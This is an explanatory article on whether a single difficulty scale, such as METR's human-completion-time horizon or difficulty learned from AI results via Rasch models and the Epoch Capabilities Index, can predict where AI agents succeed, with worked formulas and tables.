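# Can one measure of task difficulty predict where AI agents succeed?

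## What a difficulty scale is and what it is meant to predict

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without help. Agents now repair security flaws and write whole programs, yet they fail at other tasks that look no harder. A difficulty scale is meant to predict which tasks an agent will complete. It places tasks on a line from easy to hard and agents on the same line. The agent's predicted chance of success depends on how far it is above or below the task.

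The best-known scale measures difficulty by how long a person with the relevant skills, but little prior context, takes to complete the task. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only example files as a guide, takes about an hour. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes a working day. These examples come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who developed the measure at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the capabilities of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the person being timed to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would need less time, so the assumption of little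 prior context makes a real difference to the numbers.

### Why evaluators want one scale

Researchers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score, most often the percentage solved. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable. They examined 60 benchmarks for language models, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical uncertainty in that gap, and found high or very high saturation in 29.

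A benchmark can also be so hard that it fails to separate models. GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this example to explain why no single test can track AI progress over many years, because each test covers a narrow range of difficulty and models move through it quickly.

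Scores from different tests also can't be compared directly. A score of 60% on a school arithmetic test reflects a different level of ability from 60% on a test of research mathematics. Two models are directly comparable only if someone has run both on the same test, and often nobody has. If every task were placed on a single difficulty scale, an evaluator could compare a model from 2019 with one from 2026 even if they had no test in common.

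A more practical reason is that someone deciding whether to give an agent a task wants to know about that task, and an average score is a poor guide to it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A reader who knows only that score has to make the same forecast for a very easy AIME problem as for a very hard one.

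### From human time to a probability

A success curve shows an agent's probability of success as a function of task difficulty. If difficulty is measured in human time, the curve shows the agent's average success rate on tasks of each length. It normally starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones, in a stretched S shape. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, unless an author states another level.

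The usual formula for the curve is:

p = sigmoid(slope × (log2 horizon − log2 human time))

Here p is the probability of success, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so the inner bracket is the number of times the task's human time must double to reach the horizon. It is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The slope is the drop in the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), each time human time doubles. A larger slope means success falls faster as tasks get longer.

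If an agent has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives it a sigmoid(0.6 × 2) = sigmoid(1.2), or 77%, chance of success on a 30-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is sigmoid(−1.2), or 23%. This slope is realistic, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average of roughly 0.6 on METR's original software and research tasks. At that slope, each doubling of the time a human needs multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

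The slope matters as much as the horizon. The table applies the formula to three agents that all have a 2-hour horizon.

| Human time of the task | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.25 | Slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 73% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 62% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 38% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 8% | 27% | 50% |

If the slope is zero, human time does not predict success, and a time horizon read off the curve is meaningless. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half of the models on it had a slope below 0.25, because it considered the link between human time and success too weak for a time horizon to mean much.

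The slope also determines how much the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, so at a slope of 0.6 the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. The agent with a 2-hour 50% horizon therefore has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a slope of 0.25, the agent's 80% horizon would be under three minutes.

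To estimate a real agent's horizon and slope, evaluators run it several times on each of many tasks whose human time they already have. They then find the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, describes a version that also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one type of puzzle cannot dominate the result.

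The horizon is expressed in human working time, but people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. People also misread a 2-hour horizon as a 50% chance of success on every 2-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks with human times between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50% largely reflects the mix of tasks, and no one could have told from human time alone which third a given task belonged to.

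### Difficulty learned from AI results

Human time is a measure of difficulty that researchers can record before any agent has tried the task. Alternatively, they can infer a task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it, regardless of how much effort it takes a person. This is called AI difficulty. The tools for estimating it come from item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists and educational testers developed to estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test questions together.

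The Rasch model is the simplest of these methods. Each agent has one ability number, each task has one difficulty number, and

p = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and when ability is 1.2 higher, the chance is 77%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties at the start, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. A task that only strong agents solve gets a high difficulty, and an agent that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

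Under the Rasch model, the difference in difficulty between two tasks must be the same for every agent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose one agent solves task A 50% of the time and task B 77% of the time, which makes B 1.2 units easier than A. A weaker agent that solves A 23% of the time should then solve B 50% of the time. If the weaker agent instead solves B less often than A, no choice of difficulty numbers can describe both agents correctly.

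If all agents share the same slope, the time-horizon formula becomes the Rasch formula, with slope × log2 horizon as the agent's ability and slope × log2 human time as the task's difficulty. The difficulty numbers come from human completion times in the time-horizon formula and from the agents' own results in the Rasch formula. One can therefore estimate AI difficulty for a set of tasks and plot it against their human times to see how well the two agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) do this for METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

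One drawback of learned difficulties is that, unlike human time, they have no unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which applies the Rasch formula to AI agents, therefore sets the average ability to zero. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead ties the learned scale to human completion times so that readers can interpret its numbers. A learned difficulty also reflects anything else that makes agents fail, including an overly strict grader or a task that is impossible as written.

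### Three jobs for one scale

Evaluators ask a difficulty scale to do at least three things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

The most modest use of a difficulty scale is to order the tasks within one test suite, so that agents mostly solve the ones marked easy and mostly fail the ones marked hard. Learned scales do this well. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, the fitted numbers score 0.937 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that about 94% of the time the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. This score measures fit to results already collected, which is all that ordering requires.

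Predicting success on a new kind of task requires a much stronger assumption. An evaluator who fits a curve on programming tasks and applies it to bookkeeping is assuming that a bookkeeping task that takes a person an hour is as hard for the agent as a programming task that takes a person an hour. The programming data cannot test this. METR warns that a 2-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do every intellectual task that takes a person 2 hours, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

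Even within one field, which agent does best can depend on the kind of task. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents 250 tasks that required finding and repairing security flaws in real software. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, at 67%, but Muse Wonder led on programs written in Go, and GPT-6 Astra led outright on three of the ten classes of flaw. If one ability number per agent were enough to predict success, the same agent would lead in every language and class of flaw, apart from luck. Luck may well explain part of the variation, since the top four agents were within three percentage points of each other overall and each class had only 17 to 40 tasks.

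The remaining use of a difficulty scale is to measure how much AI has improved. This requires meaningful distances between tasks as well as the right order. Stretching one part of a scale and squeezing another leaves the order unchanged, but makes a steady advance look like a sudden leap or a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian found a case of this in METR's data, where AI difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore made a much easier step than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on a chart of horizons. Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that a human-time scale needs: predictiveness, meaning that human time helps predict AI difficulty, and comparability, meaning that equal steps in human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty.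 They judge predictiveness to be strong over the whole suite, so a scale can predict difficulty well and still mislead about the size of an advance.

### Mismatches, and three ways to respond to them

A mismatch case is a task, or a kind of task, whose AI difficulty is far above or below what its human time suggests. Some tasks are slow for people but easy for AI, such as finding a particular fact in a text that most people would need days to read. (METR would not count this as a long task because many readers could split the text between them, so the number of mismatches one finds depends partly on such rules.) Other tasks are quick for people but hard for AI. Almost anyone can make a cup of coffee in minutes, but METR's January 2026 list of the limitations of time horizons puts the real-world coffee-making horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from the previous autumn, at only about two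 minutes (METR, 2026).

Everyone in this debate accepts that such cases exist, but they disagree about how common the cases are and whether they occur at random or depend on the kind of task. A large and varied suite will average out random cases, but if the cases depend on the kind of task, a larger suite with the same mix of tasks will only make a biased estimate look more precise.

Researchers have taken three approaches to measuring difficulty. Some keep human time as the measure, because everyone understands the unit and it tracks AI success well on METR's software tasks. Ho and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from AI results, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. This avoids assuming that people and AI find the same things hard, but it still treats each model's ability as a single quantity. Zhou and colleagues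 replace the single number with ratings of each task on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge and understanding other minds. They predict success by comparing these ratings with an agent's profile of abilities.

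## The case for human completion time as the one measure

METR's researchers favour human time partly because people can make sense of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers it the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete about half of the software tasks that take an engineer around five hours. An employer knows roughly what five hours of an engineer's work is worth.

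Human completion time also has no upper limit, whereas a percentage stops at 100. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. Once the agent is right nearly every time, this engineer has little to gain from a better model. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish at a tolerable error rate, and so still benefits from every improvement.

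Neither advantage would matter if human time did not predict success. METR's evidence that it does begins with the paper by Kwa and colleagues.

### The original measurements

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three suites. The 97 from HCAST are software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. The seven from RE-Bench are research-engineering problems in machine learning, each with a human time of 8 hours. The researchers wrote the other 66, a new suite called SWAA, to measure models from before 2023. Each SWAA task is a single step of a software developer's work and takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

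To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that reduces the effect of one very slow person. Failed attempts do not count, and people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. For 21 tasks METR had no human attempts, so its researchers estimated the time.

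On a small set of real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain that code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times implied, but worse than the maintainers' times did. This supports METR's decision to time people with little prior context, since an agent also starts without knowing the project.

The choice of whom to time can also affect how fast progress appears. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems whose time estimates assume someone who knows the code well. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. The researchers suspect that the time estimates are too low, especially for the easier problems. Underestimating those times would stretch the lower end of the scale and make progress look faster.

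The agents used models released between 2019 and 2025, and each agent attempted every task about eight times. A run counted as a success if it reached the standard of a skilled person. On RE-Bench, for example, the agent had to match the average score of people who had worked for 7 to 9 hours.

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate across all the models and compared it with the logarithm of the time people take to complete the task. A straight line accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rate between tasks. According to METR's announcement of the paper, the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours.

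The horizons also grew at a fairly steady rate, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On average, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happened to contain easy ones would raise every model's horizon but leave the growth rate much the same. Forecasts based on the trend are also fairly tolerant of error. If every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast that used the 207-day doubling time would be off by a little under two years.

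Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Among tasks that take humans the same time, models did worse on the messier ones, but their success improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

### Why longer tasks should be harder

There is a simple argument for expecting length to matter. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent completes each with probability p, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then

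p × p × … × p = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task 50% of the time and a 240-step task 9% of the time. If each step takes a person one minute, this agent has a horizon of 69 minutes and will usually fail at a four-hour task.

The formula also explains how horizons can grow quickly while scores on short tasks hardly move. If the agent's failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, its horizon doubles to about 138 minutes. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the horizon is more than 11 hours, but the score on a test of single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.9%.

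Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the tokens, or fragments of text, that a model produces in sequence. They write the chance of getting an answer of T tokens right as e^(−LT), where L is the model's loss, a measure of how little probability it assigns to the correct next token. Halving the loss therefore doubles how long an answer can be at a fixed chance of success, but they estimate that it takes about 90 times as much training compute. The leading models' horizons doubled more than eleven times between GPT-2 and o3, and nobody multiplied training compute by 90 eleven times over. So models must have improved in some way that the formula leaves out.

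The argument leaves out recovery from mistakes. A programmer who makes an error usually sees the test fail and fixes the error, and agents have become better at this. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that in 12 of 31 runs by an early GPT-4 agent, the problem was that it kept repeating an action that didn't work. The same was true of only 2 of 32 runs by o1, a later model. The "steps" of the argument are therefore best understood as points where an agent can go wrong and fail to recover.

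This reading fits METR's rule that work many people could split between them doesn't count as one long task. METR treats solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, although getting every one right would be extremely hard under the formula. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A long task in this sense has many steps that depend on one another.

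### From many steps to a constant hazard rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a more exact version of the many-steps argument, in which each agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute of a task, counted in human time. If it is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, so an agent with a 50% chance of success at 2 hours has a 25% chance at 4 hours and a 6% chance at 8 hours. Under this hypothesis, the time horizon is a half-life, and it alone determines the agent's chance of success at any task length. Ord observed that the hypothesis explained Kwa and colleagues' data well, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

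Later analysts fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how long machines last:

p = exp(−(human time / scale)^shape)

The hazard rate is constant when the shape parameter is 1, falls when it is below 1, and rises when it is above 1. In 2026, Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then revised the hypothesis, concluding that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

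The table is for an agent with a 2-hour horizon. The last column gives values from the ordinary logistic curve with the average slope for METR's tasks.

| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (shape 0.7) | Logistic curve (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 96% | 91% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
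| 32 hours | 0.002% | 0.8% | 8% |

The curves nearly agree on short tasks but differ greatly on long ones. The 80% horizon gives some evidence about which curve is more accurate. It would be about 39 minutes with a constant hazard, a third of the 50% horizon, and about 24 minutes with a shape of 0.7, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The second figure is in line with the four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported. However, that gap depends partly on their choice of a logistic curve, so it isn't an independent test.

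A falling hazard would be encouraging for anyone who wants to give agents long projects, because an agent that got through the first few hours would be less likely to fail in each later hour. But Zhao proves that a success curve alone cannot show that the hazard is falling. The curve compares different tasks, and the differences between them can produce the same shape as a falling hazard.

Suppose, for example, that half of the tasks at every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. Average success is 73% on 30-minute tasks, 45% on 2-hour tasks and 25% on 8-hour tasks. A single constant hazard fitted to the 30-minute tasks would give 28% at 2 hours and less than 1% at 8 hours. The successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half, but an analyst who saw only the averages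 could conclude that the agent makes fewer mistakes the longer it works.

Zhao shows that this problem is general. Any logistic success curve with a slope of up to about 0.69 per doubling could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, and METR's average slope of 0.6 is within that range. The same curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises as the agent works.

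Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a 1-hour task is as difficult as succeeding once at a 2-hour task of the same kind, and the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-success horizon. In Zhao's model, this ratio corresponds to a shape parameter of about 1.6, which means that the hazard rises during a task. This is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

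This result depends on the assumption that the first hour of a 10-hour task is no harder than a 1-hour task. Zhao tested a small version of this assumption with two openly available reasoning models, on a task in which a program could check every step. In each of four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in the models' instructions. If the same is true of METR's tasks, researchers cannot tell from the end results whether agents become more or less error-prone as they work.

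Human completion time can predict success whichever account is right, because prediction only requires that success falls reliably as tasks get longer. The meaning of the horizon, however, depends on the account. Under Ord's original hypothesis, the horizon would be a property of the agent alone. If the curve's gentle slope comes largely from differences between tasks of equal length, the horizon also depends on which tasks METR collected, and something besides length must be making tasks hard.

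### Keeping the scale ahead of the models

A human-time scale is useful only up to the length of its longest tasks, and since early 2025 METR has struggled to add long tasks as fast as models have learned to do them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, introduced a suite of 228 tasks. The number with a human time of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest.

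Changing the task suite moved individual models' horizons considerably. GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, to under 4 minutes. As a result, measured progress sped up. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused the oldest models' earlier horizons instead of rerunning them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so even the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

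In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the prediction much too cautious. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the suite, leaving few long tasks that could distinguish it from a stronger model.

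METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how fragile a time horizon estimate can be. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell because occasional failures on very easy tasks force the fitted logistic curve to be shallow. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply, so it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

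The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction.

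One finding from the same analysis favours a simple scale. METR compared ways of drawing the success curve by leaving out a family of similar tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting results on the missing family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve that used human completion time, one ability number per model and a slope shared by all models. Giving each model its own slope made the predictions worse.

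An independent reanalysis supports METR's greater confidence in the trend than in the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which could also affect the doubling time.

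In May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours. With that result, it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR extended the scale in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes results on tasks with far longer estimated human times and on more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), much faster than the 196-day average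 since 2019.

The drawback of the longer scale is that most human times in the new suite are estimates. If these are as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task marked as 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. They may well be less accurate, because METR could only check its earlier estimates on tasks that somebody had completed. Researchers could time people on the shorter tasks, but for the longest ones they increasingly rely on judgment about how long a person would need.

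### What METR does not claim

METR claims less for time horizons than many people who quote them. An 8-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do an employee's daily work, since the people METR timed lacked an employee's knowledge of the job. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can grade. METR has found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. The November update included work of this kind, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

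METR also doesn't offer a horizon for near-perfect reliability, which many employers would want to know. In its January 2026 list of limitations, METR estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contained at the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had a broken grader or an impossible instruction, no agent could score above 98% even on the shortest tasks, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

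The same list includes a warning against reading much into horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, and one person can do each alone. Most human projects that last months are collaborations, so there is often no single person whose completion time METR could record.

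## The case for a difficulty score learned from AI results

Supporters of learned difficulty agree with METR that tasks and agents belong on a single scale, but they would build it from AI agents' results rather than human completion times. Agents can attempt tasks that no person has been timed on, and their results show how hard those tasks are for AI. Evaluators using such a scale would no longer need to pay professionals for thousands of hours of timed work.

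### Estimating difficulty from a table of results

Suppose three agents attempt four tasks ten times each. The table gives their successes, which are invented.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 27 of 40 |
| Agent B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 of 40 |
| Agent C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 13 of 40 |
| Total | 23 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 60 of 120 |

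The Rasch model has seven numbers to estimate here, three abilities and four difficulties. The totals give a rough first guess for each. Agent A succeeded 27 times and failed 13 times, so its starting ability is its log-odds of success, ln(27/13), or 0.73. Agent B starts at 0 and agent C at −0.73. Each task's starting difficulty is its log-odds of failure, which gives −1.19, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.19.

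We then compare the guess with the results. The guess gives agent A a sigmoid(0.73 + 1.19) = 87% chance of success on task 1, or 8.7 expected successes in ten attempts. Over all four tasks, it predicts 26 successes for agent A, one fewer than the actual total, so agent A's ability must be higher. A computer adjusts all seven numbers and repeats the comparison until the predicted total matches the actual total for every agent and every task. In the Rasch model, the numbers that produce this match also make the observed results most probable. Here, the agents' abilities are 0.90, 0 and −0.90, and the tasks' difficulties are −1.33, −0.46, 0.46 and 1.33.

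Suppose nobody had run agent C on task 4. We could still estimate the agent's ability at about −0.90 from its other results, and the task's difficulty at about 1.33 from the other two agents' results. The formula then gives agent C a 10% chance of success, which is sigmoid(−2.23). So the method can predict the result of an untested pairing, as long as the agent has attempted other tasks and other agents have attempted the task.

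The calculation gives no finite difficulty for a task that every agent fails every time, because a higher difficulty always fits the results better. Researchers either drop such tasks or add a mild assumption that pulls extreme difficulties towards the middle.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to 11,000 results from real agents. All eleven agents made four attempts at each of the 250 security tasks in CWE-bench. The four best agents were too close to separate and formed the top tier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 formed a middle tier, and the other five agents formed a lower tier. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top tier, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lower tier. In log-odds, the top tier is therefore 0.76 units above the middle tier and 1.53 above the lower tier. On a task 2 units harder than the median,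 the model gives chances of 31%, 17% and 9%.

Because every agent attempted every task, the Rasch model ranks the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. It also puts agents and tasks on a common scale. On that scale, 66 of the 250 tasks had a difficulty above the best agent's ability, so even that agent should fail them more often than not. This count is uncertain, since refitting the model to resampled data gave between 48 and 78. The fit describes results already collected and doesn't test whether one ability number per agent is enough.

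### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, and Ho and colleagues set out the original method:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50% on it. The slope here is per unit of capability, not per doubling of human time, and it depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from a low score to a high one.

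Models that have taken several tests can be used to compare how hard those tests are. Suppose an older model scores 73% on test P and 27% on test Q, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model is then 1 unit above P and 1 unit below Q, so Q is 2 units harder than P. A newer model that has taken only Q scores 73% on it, so it is 1 unit above Q and 3 units above P. It should therefore score about 95% on P.

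Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, so that the benchmarks would have enough models in common. They then chose the capability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

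With one capability number per model, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It was less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on these, where the curve is nearly flat, and Ho and colleagues think the method somewhat overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

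They also compared the index with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The R², the share of variation accounted for, was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is weaker evidence for the index than it seems, because newer models have both higher capability scores and longer horizons, and any two measures that improve over the years will correlate. A harder test would be to predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon.

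In 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian method but kept the same formula. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, recommends the method because its uncertainty estimates are better justified and it allows direct comparisons between models. Ho and colleagues had calculated one best value for each model, with an error bar showing how far that value could move before the fit became 5% worse. That bar does not give the probability that the true value lies within it. The new method calculates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published score is the average of a model's range, and its interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions hold.

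The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and has a stricter entry rule, under which a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy version of the index. A score of 95% on a nearly saturated benchmark placed a hypothetical model at 176 points, plus or minus 4, while a score further from the ceiling reduced the margin to 0.75 points.

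Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* announced the anchors for the index's current scale at launch, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out. At that pace, the same rise in score takes about two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI.

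The ECI gives each benchmark one difficulty score, so it can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones within the same benchmark. METR has its own index, the MCI. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, has appendices on the MCI's modelling method and on diagnostics for time horizons.

### From AI difficulty to human time

*BRIDGE* applies the approach to individual tasks and then converts their difficulties into human time. Its researchers, mostly at the Mila institute in Montreal, combined results on METR's original 170 tasks with results on four other benchmarks:

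- SWE-bench Verified, with 500 programming problems.
- MLE-bench, from which they took 38 machine-learning competitions.
- GDPval, which has work from 44 occupations, graded here by an AI model.
- Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

The data included results for 51% of the possible pairings of model and task. If METR had run a model on a task several times, the task counted as solved when at least half of the runs succeeded.

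The formula has one more number per task than the Rasch model:

p = sigmoid(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

Discrimination measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. A task with discrimination near zero, perhaps because its grader is erratic, provides almost no information about either kind of model.

The researchers plotted their estimated difficulties against the logarithm of human time for METR's tasks and fitted a straight line. They had reason to expect a linear relationship because horizons have grown exponentially, so their logarithm has risen steadily over time. If ability on the learned scale has also risen steadily, the two must be linearly related. The line had an R² of 0.81, although Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship is nearly flat over part of its range. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26, so a task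 3 units harder than another should take a person about 11.5 times as long.

The researchers then used the line to predict human times on benchmarks they had not used to fit it. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the recorded time. But the R² was only 0.45, which suggests that most of these tasks were of similar length, so even a rough guess would often have been close. The researchers had also removed every task that no model solved, because they could not estimate its difficulty reliably. And Cybench's human times are the times until someone first solved each challenge in a competition, whereas METR averages the times of the professionals who succeeded, so the two could differ even for the same task.

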